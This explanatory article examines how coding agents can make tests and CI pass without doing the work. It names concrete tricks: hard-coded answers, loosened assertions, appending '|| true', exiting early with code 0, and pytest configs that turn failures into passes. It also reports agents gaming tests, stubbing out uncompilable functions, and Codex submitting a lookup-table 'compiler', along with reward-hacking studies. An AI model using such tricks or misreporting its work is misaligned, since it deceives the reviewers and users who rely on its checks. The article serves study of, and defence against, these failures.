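# Why passing tests and green CI can hide gamed AI-written code

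## How tests, automated checks and review decide whether code is merged

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Such agents now write whole changes to software projects, and many teams accept the changes mainly because the project's automated tests pass. But an agent can make the tests pass without doing the work, either by writing code that handles only the tested cases or by loosening the tests. The person who approves the change then sees the same passing tests as if the work had been done. Gamed code is code, or a change to tests, that makes the checks pass without meeting the request, whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

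Coding agents have spread quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites Robbes and colleagues, who found traces of agent use in between 22% and 29% of 128,018 active projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, as of February 2026. Engineers disagree about how much to rely on passing tests when accepting this new code. Some think that passing a good set of tests is enough to justify accepting a change. Others say that the tests stop measuring the work once an agent aims at them, or that the weak point is the human reviewer who defers to the result. The procedure for deciding whether to merge code is much the same from one project to the next.

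### From request to merge

Suppose an online shop needs a function to calculate a parcel's shipping cost. A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. Shipping costs $5.00 up to 2 kg, plus $1.50 for each further whole kilogram. The project already has three tests for the function. Each test is a few lines of code that call the function with one weight and compare the result with the expected price: $5.00 at 1 kg, $6.50 at 3 kg and $17.00 at 10 kg. The line that makes the comparison is called an assertion, and the test fails if the assertion is false. A project's full set of tests is called its test suite.

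A developer gives the pricing rule to a coding agent and asks for the function. The agent reads the project, writes some code, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends this loop because an agent with no check to run stops when the work looks done, leaving the developer to notice every mistake. The developer can ask for the check in the prompt or, to make it more binding, attach a script that keeps the agent from ending its turn until the check passes. Claude Code overrides the script after eight refusals in a row. OpenAI's *Best practices* similarly advises Codex users to state in the request what must be true before the task is complete, such as that the tests pass.

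In a feedback loop, whatever reaches the developer has already passed the check, according to Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*. Failed attempts stay in the session log, which a busy developer may never open. Zilberfeld (2026), a testing consultant, writes in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* that he runs the agent, looks at whether the tests pass, and usually doesn't read the logs.

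Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a reviewer can read line by line before anyone merges it into the project's main code. Some agents do all the earlier work away from the developer's computer. GitHub's agent edits code and runs tests in a temporary environment, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. The developer can watch the session as it runs, including the agent's reasoning, the files it reads and the changes it makes, or wait until the agent finishes, opens the pull request and adds them as a reviewer.

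The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the code and runs the project's checks on every proposed change. CI repeats the test run on a machine other than the developer's and posts the results on the pull request, which shows a green check if every required check passed. A reviewer then reads the diff, the display of added and removed lines, and approves the change or asks for revisions. Anthropic advises reviewers to concentrate on intent and risk, since the results of the automated checks are already attached. Those results may also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict and search less for evidence against it.

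The project's settings determine how much of this procedure is compulsory. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes required reviews and required checks as separate options, and a team can turn on either, both or neither. By default, the rules do not apply to administrators. A team can also have a pull request merge automatically once it meets all the requirements, so a project that requires checks but no review can accept an agent's change without anyone reading the diff.

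### Why the suite is often the only judge

Checking the shipping function requires a way to find the right price. Software engineers call whatever decides whether a program's output is right an oracle. The difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle, and say that only the oracle is usually hard to set up. The right shipping price is easy to work out by hand. Ten kilograms is eight more than two, eight times $1.50 is $12.00, and so the price is $17.00. Nobody can work out the right output by hand for a program that plans routes for forty delivery vans.

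Even with easy arithmetic, somebody has to choose which weights to test. If the shop takes parcels of 1 to 30 kg in whole kilograms, there are thirty prices and the suite checks three of them. Infinitely many functions return 5.00, 6.50 and 17.00 at the three tested weights but differ at the other 27, so the suite samples the required behaviour without defining it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued long ago, in the manuscript *EWD268*, that a program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to demonstrate its correctness by sampling, so testing can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none. He concluded that a proof of correctness should rest on the text of the program. Few teams prove their programs correct. For the untested weights, they normally rely on a programmer having read the pricing rule and tried to implement it.

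Other oracles exist in principle, but for most changes the test suite is the only one anyone consults. One alternative is a written specification, but *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) observes that developers in many real projects have no detailed one and rely on test cases they make by hand. Where a specification does exist, as with the shop's one-sentence rule, it is usually in English, and CI can run only the parts that somebody has turned into tests. In differential testing, developers give the same input to two programs meant to do the same job and look for a bug wherever the outputs differ. But this requires a second implementation, which a team writing a new feature seldom has. Barr and colleagues note that without an automated oracle, a human has to judge the program's observed behaviour. Teams adopt coding agents to save that labour.

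How good an oracle a test is depends on where its expected answers came from. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by their source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a verdict. In the systems they reviewed, existing tests serve as a record of what the code currently does. Such a suite catches later changes in behaviour but misses any bug already present when it was written. Mughal and Bilal add that tests can also encode independent requirements. The three shipping tests do, because a person worked out the answers from the pricing rule. An agent might instead write its function first, run it at 5 kg, get 5.00, and add a test that expects 5.00. That assertion looks just like the others and passes, though the right price is 9.50.

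### What the green check means

A green check depends on the exit code, a number that a command returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success. For pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, *Exit codes* lists 0 when all the tests ran and passed, 1 when some failed, and 5 when no tests were found. According to GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions*, 0 becomes "success" and any other number becomes "failure". A green check on a suite run by pytest therefore means that the required commands ended without error. This rules out code that does not build and code that breaks behaviour the suite actually checks.

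A green check doesn't show whether the agent edited the tests. CI usually runs the test suite with the agent's changes included, so if one test is failing, deleting it changes the exit code from 1 to 0, just as fixing the code would. Deleting every test would fail the check with exit code 5, but deleting one of three would not. A green check also doesn't show whether all the tests ran. Developers can mark a test as skipped or expected to fail, and according to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, the tool counts such tests separately and hides their details by default to keep the output short.

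CI can also skip jobs. A CI workflow consists of jobs, each a group of commands, and a developer can attach a condition to a job so that it runs only in some circumstances. If the condition is not met, GitHub skips the job and shows its status as "Success", even when the check is required, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. However, GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* warns that when a filter on file paths skips the entire workflow, its checks stay "Pending" and block the merge. A more direct method is to append "|| true" to the test command, which makes the command line end with exit code 0 whether or not the tests pass. GitHub's May 2026 guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* lists this trick as CI gaming, along with removed tests and skipped checks, and advises reviewers to treat any weakening of CI as a reason to stop.

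The tests may also never have run the new lines. Milanese and colleagues report measurements by Dipongkor and others on 4,882 pull requests by agents. Among those that developers merged, existing tests ran 61.5% of the added executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. Where a pull request changed both code and tests, the agent's tests raised that share in 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. A team can make CI require a minimum coverage, the share of lines that tests run, so that a green check means somewhat more. But coverage only measures which lines ran, and a line that ran can still return the wrong price for every weight that no test tries.

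Reviewers can find much of the missing information in a click or two. The tab linked from the check mark can hold build logs and test results, and the diff shows every edited assertion. But reviewers have to open these and must already suspect a problem to know what to look for.

### Two ways to pass three tests

Suppose the agent in the shop example does not write the pricing rule. In Version A, it stores two answers in a small table, 6.50 for 3 kg and 17.00 for 10 kg, and returns 5.00 for every other weight. This is special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers instead of solving the general problem.

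In Version B the agent writes a formula, but charges $1.00 for each further kilogram. The tests at 3 kg and 10 kg fail, since the function returns 6.00 and 13.00. The agent then edits the tests, and the diff contains these lines:

```
- assert shipping_cost(3) == 6.50
+ assert shipping_cost(3) > 5.00
- assert shipping_cost(10) == 17.00
+ assert shipping_cost(10) > 5.00
```

A minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added one. Both new lines are weakened assertions, which means they accept wrong results that the old ones rejected. They look harmless partly because they are also true of the correct prices. A 3 kg parcel, for example, should cost more than $5.00.

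The suite reports "3 passed" and the check turns green for an honest function, for Version A and for Version B, but that doesn't show whether the prices in dollars are correct.

| Weight | Right price | Version A | Version B | Does the suite test this weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Yes |
| 3 kg | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.00 | Yes, loosened in Version B |
| 5 kg | 9.50 | 5.00 | 8.00 | No |
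| 10 kg | 17.00 | 17.00 | 13.00 | Yes, loosened in Version B |

On every 5 kg parcel, the shop undercharges by $4.50 under Version A and by $1.50 under Version B. Coverage would not reveal either error, because the three tests together run every line of both functions. A reviewer reading the diff for Version A would see unchanged tests and two unexplained prices in the function. In Version B, the function looks like sensible pricing code, and the evidence is in the changed test file, which a hurried reviewer may skim. An additional test at 5 kg, hidden from the agent, would fail on both versions.

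### Gaming, bugs and tests that ought to change

Wrong code can pass every check because of an ordinary bug, without being gamed. Suppose a programmer misreads "each further whole kilogram" as counting part of a kilogram as a whole one, and rounds up. The function gives the right answers at 1, 3 and 10 kg, so it passes the original suite, but at 2.5 kg it charges $6.50 instead of the correct $5.00. GitHub's guide has a separate heading for code that compiles and passes every test but is wrong. Its examples include missing permission checks and off-by-one errors.

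The rounding function and Version A both pass the three tests and return a wrong price for some other input, but they pass for different reasons. The rounding function is an attempt at the whole rule, and its error happens to affect only inputs that no test covers. Version A passes because the agent fitted it to the tests, and it would need a new table entry for each test that anyone added. The distinction is not always this clear. An agent might write a function that charges $5.00 up to 2 kg, $6.50 up to 3 kg and $17.00 above that, either because it misread the rule or because it worked backwards from the three expected prices. The code would be the same in both cases, so anyone who counts gamed changes will have to decide how to classify cases like this one.

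Edits to tests also have to be judged case by case, because requirements change. If the shop raises its rate to $2.00 for each further kilogram, the right prices at 3 kg and 10 kg become $7.00 and $21.00. Correct new code then fails the old tests, and whoever makes the change has to rewrite two assertions. Such edits are routine. Milanese and colleagues examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and found that about 60% changed test code, with hardly any difference between pull requests with and without detectable agent involvement. Deleting a test can be legitimate too. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs by Pinto and others, done well before coding agents existed, in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

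Sometimes the test is wrong. If someone had mistakenly charged for all ten kilograms and written 20.00 as the expected answer at 10 kg, correct code would fail and the test would need fixing. Zilberfeld saw his agent declare a test wrong and rewrite it seven times in a single build, and he points out that when code fails a test, the code, the test or both may be wrong. One of his own tests was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but it never produced the race. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) assumes for practical purposes that the pull request's author decides whether a test result is acceptable, and allows that this author may be a machine. Under that assumption, a coding agent that submits a pull request also decides whether a test its own code failed was correct.

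Whether an edit like Version B is legitimate depends on the request. If the shop had cut its rate to $1.00, Version B's function would be correct, and the honest edit to the tests would replace 6.50 with 6.00 and 17.00 with 13.00. "More than 5.00" would still be a poor assertion, because it would keep passing after the next price change and nobody would learn that the function was out of date. Agents seem to handle tests like this badly. Shang and others, whom Milanese and colleagues also cite, found on a benchmark that three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour, because the agents work in response to failures.

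For bug fixes, Anthropic advises committing a failing test first, then either blocking the agent from editing test files or rejecting any change that touches a test. This suits bug fixes because the requirement stays the same while the code changes. The rule would stop Version B but not Version A. When the shop raises its prices, it would also block the correct change, because that change has to update the tests.

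## The case for merging code because its tests pass

If a team could keep its tests sound, it might not need anyone to read the code. Some developers already work on that assumption. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) quotes Peter Steinberger, who watches his agents and sometimes looks at key parts, but says "most code I don't read." Osmani says solo developers increasingly do the same, with a test suite as a backstop.

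Agents write more code than people can read, so requiring someone to read every diff will either hold up the work or become a formality. Human review also misses defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for AI reviewers from 1,000 bugs in open-source projects, half of which got past the original review and were found only after the merge. They chose that split, so it doesn't show how often review fails, but they easily found 500 such bugs in about a hundred well-maintained projects. They also cite evidence that projects with more participation in review have fewer defects after release. The sensible version of the case for merging on passing tests therefore accepts that reading diffs is useful, but holds that an hour spent on tests achieves more.

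A test can catch the same mistake again long after it was written. If a reviewer at an online shop notices that the price for a 5 kg parcel is $4.50 too low, the shop has caught the mistake once. If someone adds a test for that price, CI will reject every later change that gets it wrong, including the fortieth change of the week, when a human reviewer would be skimming. On this view, developers should put their effort into the test suite, and passing a good suite is reason enough to merge.

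Osmani accepts only part of this case. He thinks the fast solo developers who succeed are those who built strong checks first, and that a comprehensive, language-independent test suite lets an agent write an implementation in any programming language, testing as it goes. But he still wants solo developers to run the program and click through it themselves, and he expects teams to keep a human sign-off.

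### Software factories

StrongDM, a security software company, has dropped human sign-off on code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, describes a three-person team he founded with two colleagues in July 2025. Its rules are "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications and describe how the software should behave, and agents write code and run checks until the results are good enough. McCarthy calls this a software factory.

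The team, one of the best known to give up human review, did not think passing tests were enough. It didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents began to game them. McCarthy gives the example of a function that contains only "return true", which passes a narrowly written test but does nothing useful. He also points out that an agent can rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match the code. An agent can do the same to integration and end-to-end tests, which exercise larger parts of a program together, if it can edit them.

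The team responded by writing scenarios, each of which describes something a user wants to do from start to finish, and often storing them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so they can test a model on examples it has never seen. The team also now measures success by the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, which a language model can judge, rather than by whether every test passed.

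StrongDM's team built working imitations of six outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' limits. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) explains that coding agents built the imitations from each service's public documentation, aiming for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that programmers already use to connect to it. StrongDM's agents did not write those libraries, so the libraries provide an outside check on the imitations.

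Willison, a software developer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team, which is expensive but very effective. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on running models, but Willison says the method interests him far less at $20,000 a month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the practice inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does and that regulators are not prepared for it. McCarthy gives no count of defects or incidents, so his account is better evidence of how to run such a factory than of how good its products are.

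OpenAI tried something similar but divided the work differently. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that a team there spent five months building an internal product with no hand-written code. Codex wrote the application, the tests and the CI configuration. Such a team needs another safeguard against loosened tests, because the agent that writes the code also writes the tests and the settings that determine which tests must pass. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good set of checks should direct people's attention to where it matters most rather than aim to remove them altogether.

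### Porting Bun

The most impressive case so far is the translation of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, where programmers manage much of the memory by hand, and he was tired of the crashes and leaks this caused. Rust's compiler rejects many of those memory mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought a port would take three engineers who knew the code about a year.

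*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner carried out the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026 by supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once, at a cost of around $165,000 at list prices. He is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before its release.

The existing test suite made the project possible. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the tests don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. The same tests could therefore check both the Zig version and the Rust version. A full run on one Linux system evaluates 1,386,826 assertions in 60,624 tests.

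Sumner didn't expect the experiment to work, but changed his mind when a large share of the test suite began to pass after a few days. From then on, a workflow ran about 100 test files at a time and assigned each failure to one agent to fix and two others to criticise the fix. In CI, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six platforms that Bun supports and he had checked by hand that the tests were really running. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted. That doesn't rule out an agent loosening an assertion within a test, but he planned to use Bun's existing suite unchanged.

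Tests were not the only check. The Rust compiler produced about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through. When told to get the code to compile, they again took a shortcut, replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The reviewers saw only the diff and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught bugs that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner read the translation guide and compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig. Nobody could have read all of it carefully, because the diff added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about a working year to read at 500 lines an hour.

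Two days after the merge, Liu (2026), a programmer, complained on his own website that no human had read the whole codebase. He argued that a test suite checks known behaviour on known paths and is weak evidence about error handling, extreme conditions or operations that run at the same time. Sumner's later list of mistakes partly supports his argument. The port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, an agent had left a temporary value in the code that stores long file names, which cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test had reached the new limit, but real projects did. In another, a line of code ran in the builds that developers use for debugging but was missing from the released version.

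The team fixed all 19. By July the new version had also fixed 128 bugs that were reproducible in the last Zig release, and Claude Code had been running on the Rust port since mid-June. Willison (2026) checked the claim about Claude Code by searching the installed program, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Nineteen known regressions is few for half a million lines, and it would be hard to argue that a human team reading diffs for a year would have done better.

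But a port is about the best case for relying on tests. The new program had to behave like the old one, and developers had already written tests for much of that behaviour over the years. The old code was also there to compare against. Most pull requests add something new, and the tests for it don't exist until somebody writes them.

### Less review and no more reverts

Ordinary work in a large organisation is a harder test. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. (Some of that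 was a general trend. After allowing for it, He and colleagues estimate that developers who used AI produced about 1.46 times as much as before.)

The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled and pull requests got less review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
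| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

If human review had been catching many serious defects, one would expect more problems after the merge, but He et al. didn't find them. The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence, since an easier review lets more through, but the fall in reverts does support the claim that reading diffs adds less than people think.

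The study's results are weaker support for relying on tests. The study doesn't assess the company's test suites, and AI reviewers took over much of the reading, so it can't show whether the tests, the AI reviewers or luck kept the reverts down.

Counting reverts also misses faults, because a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose the shop merges Version A and undercharges for every 5 kg parcel. Customers rarely report being undercharged, so the project's history will show a successful merge and no revert until somebody checks the accounts. In their paper, He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

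But the researchers also estimated that, by April 2026, use of AI had raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes may be for old bugs that nobody previously had time for, or for new ones that the agents introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records of the reported bugs. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature, though the researchers describe this check as coarse.

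### What the suite has to be like

Bun and StrongDM got their results under conditions that many projects don't meet. A passing suite justifies a merge only if it runs the lines that changed, its expected results come from somewhere other than the code under test, and the author of the change can't alter the suite unnoticed.

It is easy to measure whether tests run the changed lines, and *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) does so. Milanese and colleagues quote its coverage figures. The sample contains pull requests from five coding agents, 532 in Java projects and 4,350 in Python projects. Of these, 4,387 changed the program itself, and the rest changed only tests. Agents added or edited tests in 49.6% of the 4,387.

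Existing tests may run the new lines even when a change adds no tests of its own. To check, the researchers measured coverage with the agents' own test changes removed. They could do this only for merged pull requests in projects that they managed to build and that had at least ten from agents, which left 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Added executable lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
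| The same share for the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Where the agent changed tests: coverage without its changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Where the agent changed tests: coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Added lines in error-handling blocks that no test ran | 86.0% | 81.0% |

In nearly two-thirds of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the agent's new lines, so a green check is no evidence that the new code works. Agents' own tests helped less than one might hope. When they failed to raise coverage in Python, the agent had usually added tests, but they ran code other than its new lines. Error handling had the worst coverage, as Liu had warned about Bun, although the Java figure for it is based on only 43 lines.

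Developers don't seem to insist on tests either. The researchers found that developers merged 77% of the pull requests that changed the program but not the tests, compared with 62% of those that changed both. The first group may contain easier changes.

The Java figures come from ten projects, most of them smaller than the typical project in the sample. The study also doesn't compare agents with people, so it can't show that agents test their work less. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared matched pairs and found that agents' pull requests included evidence of testing more often than people's did, but its instrument agreed with human raters far too rarely for the result to be reliable.

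Someone who wants to merge code because its tests pass can accept all of this and treat it as a list of things to fix. CI can reject any change that adds lines no test runs, and Dipongkor and colleagues suggest giving agents the same coverage measurement before they submit. A team can keep its scenarios where the agents can't reach them, as StrongDM often does, or count skipped and deleted tests, as Sumner did. Independent expected results are harder to get because they require either a person to work out the answers or an older program that already produces them. A team that adopted agents to save labour may not want to pay for that person.

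Even then the suite might be too small. Version A of the shipping function meets all these conditions and still charges the wrong price at 5 kg. A defender will reply that three tests are not a good suite, and for the shop this reply is sufficient. If the suite tested each of the thirty weights the shop accepts, even a function that only looked up the expected prices would charge every customer correctly, but few programs have so few possible inputs.

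## The case that tests stop measuring the work once an agent aims at them

When no test covers an input, a team trusts that whoever wrote the code tried to implement the whole rule. Critics of merging on a green check argue that this trust is much less justified when an agent writes code to make the suite pass.

An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass is searching through possible programs, and it stops at the first one that passes. That program may be correct, or it may only match the tested cases. A long search suggests that correct programs were hard to find, so a pass at the end of one is weaker evidence that the code behaves correctly where no test covers it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure in a way its designers did not want.

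### Searching until something passes

Suppose a company gives an agent equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. On an easy task, each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. On a hard task, those chances are 2% and 8%. All other attempts fail the tests, and the agent retries until one passes or it runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks that end with a green check | Green results that are correct |
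|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 89% |
| 10 | 83% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 59% |

The agent and the tests are the same in every row. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right and *f* is the chance that it is wrong but passes, then a passing program is right with probability *p* / (*p* + *f*), regardless of the number of attempts. That probability is only 20% on the hard tasks, where extra attempts add most of their passes. Retrying raises the share of tasks the agent solves from 41% to 59%, but it also raises the share that end with a wrong program passing the tests from 5% to 41%.

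*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers have since written much larger sets for the same exercises. Stroebl and his co-authors had models write 50 or more programs per exercise, then ran those that passed the original tests on the larger sets. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs turned out to be wrong. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When Stroebl and his co-authors penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero.

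*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of wrong passes on three sets of exercises. However, Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the effect to exercises with poor tests, as someone who trusts good test suites would have predicted.

Their models also retried blindly, whereas a coding agent reads the failure message and edits in response, which can help or hurt. If a test fails because the shipping function returned 6.00 instead of 6.50 for a 3 kg parcel, the agent can correct the rate per kilogram or add an exception for 3 kg, and either edit will make the test pass. The agents that ported Bun to Rust mostly ended up with working code, probably because the test suite was enormous and translating the old code was easier than faking the results.

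Agents don't always take a shortcut that is open to them. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark task to build a fluid flow simulator. A 134-line program got full marks on the tests without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and always reported zero for one of the required diagnostics. Yet the three strongest models all wrote real solvers, of between 477 and 1,560 lines. The optimisation argument therefore depends on what the agent tends to do, which training can change, as well as on what the suite accepts.

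### When passing tests is the reward

Developers train many coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic evaluator scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score often depends on whether the tests pass. If a wrong program passes, training rewards the model for writing it.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in single models before looking at how it spreads between agents. They trained four fairly small open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 1,461 hard competitive-programming problems.

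Hu and colleagues' lenient evaluator used pytest and loaded any files the model had submitted, which allowed at least three ways to cheat. A submission could end the process early with exit code 0, which means success in CI. It could return an object that compares as equal to anything. Or it could include a pytest configuration file that changes failures to passes in the report. A strict evaluator called the function directly on the same inputs and compared the text of its answers, so none of these tricks worked. The reward depended on the lenient result, and the strict one was used only to check whether the code was actually correct.

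In one set-up, the prompt described all three tricks, and the lenient pass rate rose in all four models while the strict rate stayed near zero. Some versions of the prompt told the model not to use the tricks, which delayed and somewhat reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it.

In the other set-up, the models trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents before the reinforcement learning. These documents described the tricks and called them misaligned, while the prompt didn't mention the tricks. The lenient pass rate again rose above the strict rate in all four models, and the three tricks explained most of the difference. In the two Qwen models, even the strict passes came mainly from code with the test cases written into it, which the strict evaluator accepted because it used the same test inputs.

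The reasoning that the models generated before the code often contained no mention of the cheating. In the set-up with synthetic documents, any mention was missing from nearly all the confirmed cases for two of the models and from just under a third for the other two.

In both set-ups, the models are told about the exploits. Hu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the documents, and those models rarely passed even the lenient evaluator. So the experiments show that rewarding a model for passing tests can make a habit of exploits it already knows about, but not that a small model will discover them. The problems were also so hard that the models hardly ever earned the reward honestly, so training had little to reinforce except the exploits. The documents are meant to stand in for what a model might learn about testing tools from ordinary training data. That seems reasonable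 for large commercial models, since pytest's configuration files and exit codes are publicly documented.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less to worry about when nobody planted an exploit. Zhang trained two versions of a small model on 250 of the MBPP exercises. One was rewarded for passing the original tests (about three per exercise), and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged just under half to be genuinely wrong.

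But such programs didn't become more common over 400 training steps, and on exercises kept out of training the two versions finished only 0.2 percentage points apart. Because the untrained model already produced the same wrong answers, Zhang concludes that the weak tests were rewarding existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, though Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

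One likely reason the results differ is that ending the test process early works on every problem, so a model that does it once earns a reward for doing it again on the next. Zhang's wrong programs were ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the tests for one exercise, and they gave the model no general method to learn. If this explanation is right, a test environment that an agent can tamper with is worse to train on than one with too few tests.

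### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when finished agents, rather than models in training, work towards passing tests they can see. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that it can run as it works. The researchers also have a second set of tests, the held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

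The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features, as a real user would. A task has an average of 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

so a program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, which shows that a gap of zero is possible.

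Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source agent that works with many models) about 2,000 times. An outer program prompted the agent for one version of the code after another and selected which to develop further. The researchers tried three strategies for this search, including AIDE, which several of them had helped create.

Visible scores were near the maximum for all the agents, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points under each of the three strategies. A developer who saw only the visible results could not have told the good programs from the bad ones.

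Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, the level that nine runs in ten stay below, the gap grew by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in reference program size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests.

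The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and in several settings the worst gaps grew, which suggests that the agents didn't simply need more time. In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the tasks had a program that ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a full model that used it. After 100 steps, 57.8% did. Some of these programs may have been real improvements to a part that took up little of the total time.

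Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The Codex and Claude Code runs used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models now have successors, so current gaps may be smaller.

SpecBench can't show how much of the gap comes from aiming at the tests. Every agent could run the visible tests, so there is no comparison group that worked from the specification alone. Tests that combine features are also harder than tests of single features, and a programmer who had seen neither set would probably do worse on the combined tests too. The gap is still a good measure of how much a visible pass rate overstates a program's quality, which can be a lot for large programs.

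### A false compiler and a real database

In the most extreme case in SpecBench, Codex was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex ran the C programs from the visible tests through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it submitted computes a short fingerprint of the program it receives, looks it up in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. It can't compile any other program. Version A of the shipping function uses the same method on a much smaller scale.

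Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. AIDE chose the table over it because AIDE ranks programs by their visible scores.

| | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |

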